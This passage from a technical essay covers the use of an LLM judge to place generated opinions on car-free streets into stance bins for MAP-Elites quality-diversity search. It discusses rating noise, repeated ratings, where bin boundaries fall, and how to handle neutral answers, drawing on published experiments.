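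The judge's errors affect the bins for rare views most. Suppose the model writes 90 neutral answers and 10 that weakly oppose the closures, and the judge puts a tenth of each group in the other's bin. The bin for weak opposition then receives nine answers that belong there and nine neutral ones. If both groups are equally well written, that bin's elite has an even chance of being neutral, even though the judge was right 90% of the time.

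Noise also makes an archive look more varied than it is. If 20 nearly identical answers had a true stance in the middle of one of 20 bins, a judge with an error of 0.05 would spread them over four or five bins on average. Coverage would rise, but readers would find the same position under several labels.

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, report a related bias in robotics. MAP-Elites tends to favour solutions whose measured behaviour varies a lot between trials, because they can enter many cells. The equivalent in text would be a vague answer that the judge reads as support one time and opposition another.

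Flageat and Cully tested how much of an archive is real by measuring each stored solution 512 times, taking the median and sorting the solutions again. After this correction, standard MAP-Elites did worse on one walking task than a version that generated random solutions instead of improving stored ones. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) calls the uncorrected collection an illusory archive.

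### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to rate each answer several times and average the results. Averaging N independent ratings reduces the error from σ to σ/√N, so halving it takes four ratings. With 20 bins and an error of 0.05 per rating, each answer needs 16 ratings to bring the share of misplaced answers down to 20%.

Averaging removes only the part of the error that varies between ratings, though that part can be considerable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the most stable of 12 judge models reached only 70–80% agreement on scales of 1–5 and 1–10. But if a judge always mistakes irony for support, averaging more ratings does not correct the error. Suppose an error of 0.05 combines a random part of 0.03 with a consistent part of 0.04. With 20 bins, even unlimited ratings would then reduce the share of misplaced answers only from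 63% to 56%.

Using different judges reduces the effect of mistakes that only one model makes. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the average of six models differed from the human average by 0.111 on the 0–5 scale, compared with 0.135 for the best single model. The difference would have been about 0.07 if the models' errors had been independent, so the models evidently shared many of their mistakes.

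The program can also limit repeated ratings to answers already in the archive. When a second rating moves an elite to another cell, its old cell may be left empty. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* calls this problem drifting elites. Keeping several answers in each cell solves it, because the next-best answer can replace the one that moved.

Extract-ME, introduced by Flageat and colleagues, combines the two ideas. It uses a quarter of its evaluations on stored solutions and keeps up to eight per cell. It matched or beat the best competing method on every robotics task in its main comparison. Rating every new solution 32 times also worked well on a simple task where only the placement was noisy, but this allowed only 32 new solutions per round of 1,024 evaluations, and the method explored poorly on harder tasks.

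*Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) describes a different approach that needs no repeated ratings. It keeps up to 50 solutions per cell and adds every new one. Once a cell is full, each new solution replaces a randomly chosen one, whatever their scores. Within a cell, solutions with higher scores are more likely to be selected as parents. Correctly placed solutions tend to produce offspring in the same cell, so they gradually replace misplaced ones.

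This method is a poor fit for a small text archive. With 120 cells of 50 places each, 2,000 answers could fill at most a third of the 6,000 places, so few cells would have to replace anything. A rewrite can also change an answer's stance completely, in which case the offspring's stances are weak evidence of where the original answer belongs. In the 2025 comparison, the method did poorly when placement noise was large compared with the cells, as it is with 20 stance bins.

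The table shows the main options for the question of car-free streets with a budget of 10,000 calls, where writing an answer takes one call and rating it takes four. The last two columns assume that σ starts at 0.05 and that all of the error is random.

| Method | New answers | Misplaced, 5 bins | Misplaced, 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stance rating each | 2,000 | 20% | 63% |
| Four stance ratings each | 1,250 | 10% | 39% |
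| Sixteen stance ratings each | 500 | 5% | 20% |
| Three extra stance ratings for the top three answers in each of 120 cells | 1,784 | 10% of those checked | not applicable |
| A quarter of all ratings spent on stored answers | about 1,580 | varies | varies |

Sixteen ratings per answer would leave 500 answers for the 480 cells that 20 stance levels create, or about one answer per cell. Checking only the leading answers after the search takes far fewer calls. With five levels, it takes 1,080, as many as 216 new answers would need, and the program can move any answer whose average rating falls in another bin. The program should check more candidates for rare views, where misplaced answers are most likely to rank first.

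### Whether fine bins could still help the search

Even if the judge often confuses neighbouring bins, fine bins could still help the search by keeping answers that a coarse grid would discard too early. Merging 20 bins into five for the reader brings the share of misplaced answers back to 20%, the same as if the search had used five bins from the start.

*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* offers some indirect support. Rating each new solution repeatedly before admitting it led to smaller archives on two of the four robot tasks. The paper suggests that this shut out fragile early solutions that could have led to better ones. Methods that admitted solutions first and re-rated them later generally did better. However, those fragile solutions behaved differently from one trial to the next, whereas an answer about car-free streets is the same text every time the judge reads it. The experiment also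 compared ways of handling noise rather than numbers of cells.

The value of finer bins depends on how precisely the judge rates stance. Suppose the true stances of a set of answers are spread evenly across one of five levels. If the judge's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.05, about 57% of the variation in the ratings reflects real differences in stance, so splitting the level into four bins preserves some of those differences. The share falls to 25% at a σ of 0.1 and about 15% at 0.14, so the smaller bins would divide the answers almost at random.

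A random division also keeps extra answers, but inefficiently. Suppose one coarse cell receives 16 answers of random quality between 0 and 1. Splitting them at random into four groups and keeping the best of each gives an average quality of 0.80. Keeping the four best of the 16 gives 0.85 with the same number of parents. The random split does protect some weaker answers that might lead to better ones, but a rule that keeps answers with new arguments would select for them directly.

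A pilot could show whether finer stance labels from a particular judge improve the search. With the same budget for each, the designer would run one search with 20 stance bins and another with five levels, each split into four parts to which the program assigns answers at random, so that both searches have the same number of cells. A different judge would then rate all the answers, and the program would sort them into the same five levels. If the search with 20 stance bins does not produce better or more varied answers, the finer labels add nothing, and the designer can use five levels and keep several answers in each cell.

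## Where the boundaries fall on a stance scale

A designer who settles on five stance levels still has to set the boundaries between them. If the judge rates answers about car-free streets from 0 (total opposition) to 10 (total support), weak support could start at 5.5, 6 or 7. Moving that boundary changes which answers compete for the same bin, and therefore which ones a reader sees.

### What an ordinal scale permits

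An ordinal scale records only an order, so any change to its numbers that keeps the order gives an equally good scale. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) defines ordinal scales this way and limits calculations on them to comparisons and statistics built from comparisons, such as the median. Squaring every stance rating is therefore allowed, because more supportive answers still get higher numbers. But squaring turns the step from 1 to 2 into a step from 1 to 4, and the step from 9 to 10 into one from 81 to 100. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018) calls an unevenly stretched scale a "rubber scale", since the meaning of a unit varies along its length.

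Equal-width bins depend on those distances. Suppose nine answers have ratings of 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Squaring each rating and dividing by 10 gives 0.1, 0.4, 1.6, 2.5, 3.6, 4.9, 6.4, 8.1 and 10. The answers stay in the same order, and the new ratings still fit a scale from 0 to 10. The table names each answer by its original rating and shows how three bins divide the answers.

| Boundaries | Original ratings | Rescaled ratings |
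|---|---|---|
| Equal widths | 1, 2 / 4, 5, 6 / 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 4, 5 / 6, 7, 8 / 9, 10 |
| Equal shares by rank | 1, 2, 4 / 5, 6, 7 / 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 4 / 5, 6, 7 / 8, 9, 10 |

With bins of equal width, four of the nine answers change bins although their text stays the same. Boundaries set by rank put the lowest third of the answers in one bin, the middle third in the next and the highest third in the last, whatever their values.

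A CVT built from evenly spread points has the same weakness, since on one axis it produces equal-width bins. Fitting its centres to the nine answers does not help either, because in the tightest split into three groups, the lowest group holds two answers before the rescaling and four after it.

Averages also depend on the distances between points on the scale. Suppose the judge rates one answer 5, 5 and 5, and another 1, 4 and 9. The first answer has the higher average, 5 against 4.7, but on the rescaled version it averages 2.5 and the second averages 3.3. The first has the higher median on both versions. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021) describes the traditional rule that medians and percentiles suit ordinal scales, while means need an interval scale. According to *Towards Ordinal Data Science* (2023), researchers have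 argued about that rule for more than 70 years. Averaging a judge's ratings is still reasonable for an archive if it makes the ratings more accurate.

Switching the judge model can stretch the scale, much as squaring the scores does. When Licht and colleagues had models score campaign advertisements without worked examples, a large Qwen model and a large Llama model ranked them about equally well, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.89 with human judgments. But on a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's typical error was 0.29 and Qwen's was 0.13. With equal-width bins, many of the advertisements would land in different bins depending on the model. Setting boundaries by rank would reduce the disagreement, except where Llama gave advertisements the same score, since no boundary can separate them.

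### Twenty bins placed two ways

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* includes the only direct test of boundary placement on written opinions among the experiments discussed so far. It compared two ways of dividing the judge's probability of one label, such as "positive", into 20 bins between 0 and 1. The first used equal bins 0.05 wide. The second had seven narrow bins at each end of the scale, the outer four 0.005 wide and the next three 0.01 wide. The remaining six bins, between 0.05 and 0.95, had boundaries at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so only two bins covered the middle 60% of the scale.

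Bradley and colleagues compared the settings on opinions about vegetables and on spy stories sorted from horror to romance.

| | Opinions on vegetables | Horror to romance |
|---|---|---|
| Higher QD score | Unequal bins | Equal bins |
| More even spread of texts | Unequal bins | Equal bins |
| What went wrong in the other setting | Most texts landed in the end bins, and a middle bin stayed empty | Most stories landed in the middle bins, and the horror half lacked good ones |

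Both differences in QD score were statistically significant. They went in opposite directions because the judge used the scale differently for opinions and stories. It was nearly certain about most opinions, so their scores fell near the ends of the scale, where the unequal setting had most of its bins. It was less certain about the stories, so many of their scores fell between 0.2 and 0.8, where that setting had only two bins.

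Bradley and colleagues conclude that the judge's probabilities track genre better than they track sentiment. Alternatively, many of the stories may have been neither horror nor romance. The prompt allowed only those two answers, and a judge may well split its probability between them when neither fits.

The texts support the second explanation. With equal bins, four of the five example stories describe the same burglary, in which a spy steals jewels from a politician's mansion and then comes back for the money in the safe. These four fall in bins ranging from the horror end to well into the romance half. With unequal bins, the examples range from a plan to poison a politician and cook his organs to a spy who is in love with a politician. The equal bins had the higher QD score, but a reader looking for horror and romance would probably prefer the archive with unequal bins.

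For opinions, the unequal bins did better by both measures. The most positive example from the equal bins praises vegetables for their vitamins but calls them "a little boring". The one from the unequal bins expresses a preference for vegetables over meat because they taste better. The most negative example from the unequal bins calls vegetables disgusting, while the one from the equal bins expresses only a dislike of their taste.

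These examples come from late in the search, one per bin, so they are weaker evidence than a blind comparison of the full archives. The QD scores are also hard to compare, because a setting can score higher just by having its boundaries where the judge's scores usually fall. Bradley and colleagues do not mention sorting both sets of texts into common bins. They used unequal boundaries by default because, after reading the texts, they judged that these bins better matched how people perceive the differences.

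### Confidence and strength

The judge's probability of "positive" measures its confidence that a text is positive, not how strongly positive the text is. The sentence "On balance, the city should close one street" is clearly but mildly in favour. A judge could give "positive" a probability of 0.99 both for that sentence and for a demand to ban every car. A furious answer full of irony might score 0.5 because the irony makes its side hard to classify.

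This happens with the vegetable texts. The table lists some of the scores Bradley and colleagues print, with the bin each score falls in when the bins are numbered from 0 to 19.

| Text, in summary | Judge's score | Equal bin | Unequal bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has always hated vegetables | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Generally dislikes them but has heard they are healthy | 0.029 | 0 | 4 |
| Has no firm opinion and feels ashamed of not eating them | 0.029 | 0 | 4 |
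| Has no opinion and notes that people differ | 0.378 | 7 | 9 |
| Would rather have vegetables than meat | 0.940 | 18 | 12 |
| Will eat them on a doctor's advice | 0.977 | 19 | 15 |
| Is in love with vegetables | 0.995 | 19 | 18 or 19 |
| Calls plant-based foods good and recommends them for children | 0.999 | 19 | 19 |

On the negative side, hatred scores lower than mild dislike, so confidence does seem to rise with the strength of the opinion. But a writer with no firm opinion gets the same score as one with a mild dislike. On the positive side, the scores don't follow strength. Obeying a doctor scores higher than preferring vegetables to meat, and recommending vegetables for children scores higher than loving them. A third text whose writer claims to have no opinion scored 0.881, but that writer is undecided only about which vegetables to eat and leans in favour of eating them.

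Narrow bins at the ends can help if the judge's confidence rises with the strength of support. Suppose a neutral answer has even odds of "positive" and each step of support multiplies the odds by 20. Weak support then has odds of 20 to 1, a probability of 0.952, and strong support has odds of 400 to 1, a probability of 0.998. Equal bins of 0.05 put both in the top bin, but the unequal boundaries separate them. Moving boundaries can correct for uneven spacing, but if the judge is equally sure about weak and strong support, no boundary can separate them.

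The logarithm of the odds stretches the ends in the same way. It turns a score b into log(b/(1 − b)), so in the example each step of support has the same length. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* applies this formula to its axes and describes the choice as critical to its algorithm's success. The paper uses the formula because the algorithm pushes similar solutions apart and its mathematics assumes a space without edges. Although that reason is unrelated to judges, the paper provides a practical case in which changing distances without changing the order affected a search.

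There is some evidence that a classifier's confidence can stand in for strength. In *Five Psycholinguistic Characteristics for Better Interaction with Users* (2020), a classifier labeled posts as emotional or not. It gave "not emotional" a probability of 85% to 99% for easy cases without emotion and 40% to 60% for difficult ones, a pattern that held for over 94% of the test posts. The paper suggests using this probability to measure emotional intensity. But the test compared easy cases with difficult ones, not mild emotion with strong emotion, so it shows only that the probability tracks difficulty.

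Confidence ratings also stop being informative once most texts are clear. *Using LLMs to Establish Implicit User Sentiment of Software Desirability* (2024) asked models for a sentiment score and a separate confidence level. GPT-4o reported high confidence for an average of 42 out of 50 sets of user comments. Its confidence was high for clearly positive and negative sets and lower for one near the midpoint. Such ratings can separate neutral comments from the rest, but not mild praise from strong praise.

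A designer can avoid the problem by asking about strength directly. In *Emotion Ratings* (2021), people said whether a sentence was emotional, how confident they were, and how strong the emotion was on a scale from 1 to 3. The paper's full title describes intensity, confidence and agreement as entangled, so separate questions may not give fully separate answers. For car-free streets, the judge can choose among levels such as weak and strong support. Any uncertainty is then about which level applies rather than which side the answer is on.

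### Which answers compete

Bin boundaries determine which answers compete with each other. With the unequal bins, texts about vegetables scoring 0.51 and 0.79 compete even if one is balanced and the other favourable, while near-identical texts at 0.994 and 0.996 fall in different bins and are both kept. Weak answers are also more likely to stay in a narrow or rarely visited bin, since few other answers land there to replace them.

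Archives that use distances instead of fixed cells have no such edges, but they can still lose extreme answers. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* describes an "erosion effect", in which solutions far from the rest of the collection are gradually replaced by better ones that are slightly closer in. An uncompromising case against car-free streets could be replaced by a better-written but slightly milder one, and that one by another milder still. With a fixed bin for strong opposition, this drift can go no further than the bin's edge.

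Boundaries affect both competition and the contents of the archive. Suppose, for example, that 70% of 2,000 answers take a moderate position on car-free streets, and the rest clearly oppose or support them. Within each stance bin, the answers spread evenly over the 24 combinations of value and tone. The designer considers three sets of stance bins. Average quality is calculated with the best-of-m model, in which an average draft scores 0.5.

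| Bins for opposition, moderate, support | Answers per moderate cell | Answers per firm cell | Average moderate elite | Average firm elite | Moderate share of archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 3 | 58 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 14% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 58 | 12.5 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 33% |
| 1, 5, 1 | 12 | 12.5 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 71% |

In the first design, each moderate answer has beaten dozens of rivals, while each firm answer has beaten about three. A reader may conclude that the moderate case is stronger when it has only faced more competition. The third design gives every cell about the same amount of competition, but it uses five bins to separate moderate answers that a reader may find interchangeable.

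The last column matters if the designer trains a model on the archive. In the first design, a training set with one answer from each filled cell would contain about six firm answers for every moderate one, although the original model wrote mostly moderate answers. A model trained on this set could learn to take sides more often. The set would also contain better arguments for moderation than for either side. In the third design, 71% of the training set would be moderate, almost the same share as in the original model's answers.

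None of these shares is the natural one, so the designer should choose the shares and then weight the answers to match. Equal thirds in the first design would require counting each moderate answer 2.33 times and each firm answer 0.78 times. Weighting corrects the proportions but adds no arguments, so the moderate third would still consist of the same 24 answers. If the program has kept every rated answer, it can add more moderate ones instead.

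Dividing a range into more bins also makes the search draw more parents from it, because MAP-Elites picks each filled cell equally often as a parent. In a full archive with the unequal bins of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, 70% of parents would have scores within 0.05 of an end of the scale, compared with 10% for equal bins. Such parents may produce more extreme offspring. In the genre experiment, more stories landed between 0 and 0.05 when that range had seven bins than when it had one. This result is consistent with such an effect, although Bradley and colleagues present it as a sign of finer detail.

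### Ways to set the boundaries

| Method | How it works | Unchanged by order-preserving rescaling | Main risk for stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal widths | Divides the numbers into equal intervals | No | Crowded and empty bins |
| Set by hand | The designer picks cut-offs | Only if the designer resets them | Cut-offs suit one judge or question |
| Quantiles | Puts an equal share of a sample in each bin | Yes | Rare positions share a bin |
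| Sliding | Recalculates quantiles during the search | Yes | Labels change meaning |
| Defined in words | The judge matches answers to descriptions | Yes, because it uses no numbers | Vague descriptions |

Quantile bins even out the competition along the stance axis, but they split the positions a model writes most often and merge the ones it seldom writes. Suppose 4% of its answers strongly oppose car-free streets, 10% weakly oppose them, 26% are neutral, 50% weakly support them and 10% strongly support them. With five bins holding equal shares, the lowest bin contains all the opposition and some neutral answers. Only a fifth of its answers are strongly opposed, so the best strongly opposed answer could easily lose its place to a milder one. Weak support fills two bins and half of a third.

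The designer could instead take the quantiles from public comments and keep them fixed during the search. The bins would then reflect positions that people hold rather than those the model tends to generate. But if few commenters were opposed, they would still share a bin.

Fontaine, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced sliding boundaries in *Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries*. They searched for strong decks in the card game Hearthstone and placed them on a grid by the average and variance of their cards' costs. After every 100 decks, the program sorted all the decks found so far along each axis and set the boundaries at evenly spaced percentiles. The grid also grew in regular steps from 2 × 2 to 20 × 20 cells over 10,000 evaluations, or 25 for each cell of the final grid.

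The decks covered most of the possible combinations of average and variance, with some regions oversampled. Fontaine and colleagues report that a growing grid did better than one of fixed size in preliminary tests. They include no run with fixed boundaries, so their experiment shows that sliding boundaries can work but can't show whether they work better. Dividing candidates equally along each axis also does not guarantee equal numbers in each cell. If decks with a low average tend to have low variance, the cell for low average and high variance will still get few candidates.

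*Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) presents sliding boundaries as a way to handle spaces the designer does not know in advance. A stance scale is different because its ends and middle already have meanings. If the boundaries slide, an answer stored as weak opposition may be reclassified as neutral during the search, even though its text has not changed. Two elites can also end up in the same cell, and the program then has to drop one or keep both.

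Bins defined in words keep their meaning. For car-free streets the descriptions might be:

- **Strong opposition:** rejects all closures.
- **Weak opposition:** opposes the scheme but would accept a small or temporary closure.
- **Neutral:** weighs both sides and recommends neither.
- **Weak support:** favours closures with substantial limits or conditions.
- **Strong support:** favours closures as the general rule.

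Someone who disagrees with a label can point to a condition or a missing recommendation.

Clear descriptions do not guarantee accurate labels. Licht and colleagues gave models worked examples chosen to mark different points on the scale, and these did not consistently improve the scores over five random examples. They used models from 2024 and tested examples rather than definitions, but the result is a good reason to check the judge on a pilot.

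The designer can also combine descriptions with numerical ratings. Readers label perhaps 50 answers using the five descriptions, and the program picks the four cut-offs on the judge's scale that reproduce the most labels. If the judge's scale were stretched, the cut-offs would move with it and each bin would hold the same answers. A new judge requires new cut-offs, which can be set using the same 50 labelled answers. This seems the best option for most stance scales, because the boundaries follow differences that readers recognize and still adjust to the judge. If too few answers fall into some levels, naming those levels in the prompt is better than moving their boundaries.

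### The neutral point

Putting answers in order does not show which ones are neutral. In the rescaled example, the neutral answer moved from 5 to 2.5, so it was no longer in the middle of the scale. The median answer may not be neutral either. If half of the answers weakly support car-free streets and another tenth strongly support them, the median answer is weakly supportive. The neutral point has to be defined by a description or by examples that readers accept as neutral.

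An even number of bins usually puts a boundary at the neutral point, as in both settings in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, which have a boundary at 0.5. The archive then keeps two balanced answers scoring 0.49 and 0.51, and files one as leaning against and the other as leaning in favour. A reader who opens the mildest bin on either side may find no argument for that side.

An odd number of bins can give neutral its own bin. Suppose the judge's scale runs from 0 to 10, neutral is exactly 5, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. A boundary at 5 would split the neutral answers by chance, half into support and half into opposition. With a neutral bin from 4 to 6, only 5% of them would land outside it. That share rises to 32% if the standard deviation is one point, so a less accurate judge needs a wider neutral bin, which leaves less room for weak support and weak opposition.

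The difficulty with a neutral bin is that very different answers end up in it. *Over a Decade of Social Opinion Mining* (2020) lists classification schemes whose third category, beside positive and negative, is neutral, objective, contradictory, uncertain or irrelevant. For car-free streets, all of the following could land in the middle:

- a careful comparison of both sides
- a factual description of the scheme
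- an admission that the writer has not decided
- a passionate answer that supports one half of the scheme and attacks the other
- an answer about something else

These answers are not interchangeable, and the middle bin may keep one that is useless to a reader. In the vegetable experiment with unequal bins, the writer of the example from just above the midpoint repeatedly claims both to like vegetables and not to like them. The example scored 0.99 for quality because the quality prompt tested only whether a text was about the topic.

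The neutral bin's description should require an answer to compare the two sides. The quality check can reject off-topic and undecided answers before they reach the archive. A mixed answer, which supports one part of a proposal and opposes another, is harder to place because its author may feel strongly about both parts. If many answers are mixed, the question probably combines two, such as whether to close the main street and whether to close the streets around it, and each needs its own stance scale.

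Putting a bin boundary at neutral makes sense when the reader has to vote yes or no and wants the best case for each. The designer should then tell the model to recommend one side, and should reject answers that don't. Otherwise the bins nearest the boundary will fill with balanced answers, and the judge's error will decide which side each one lands on.
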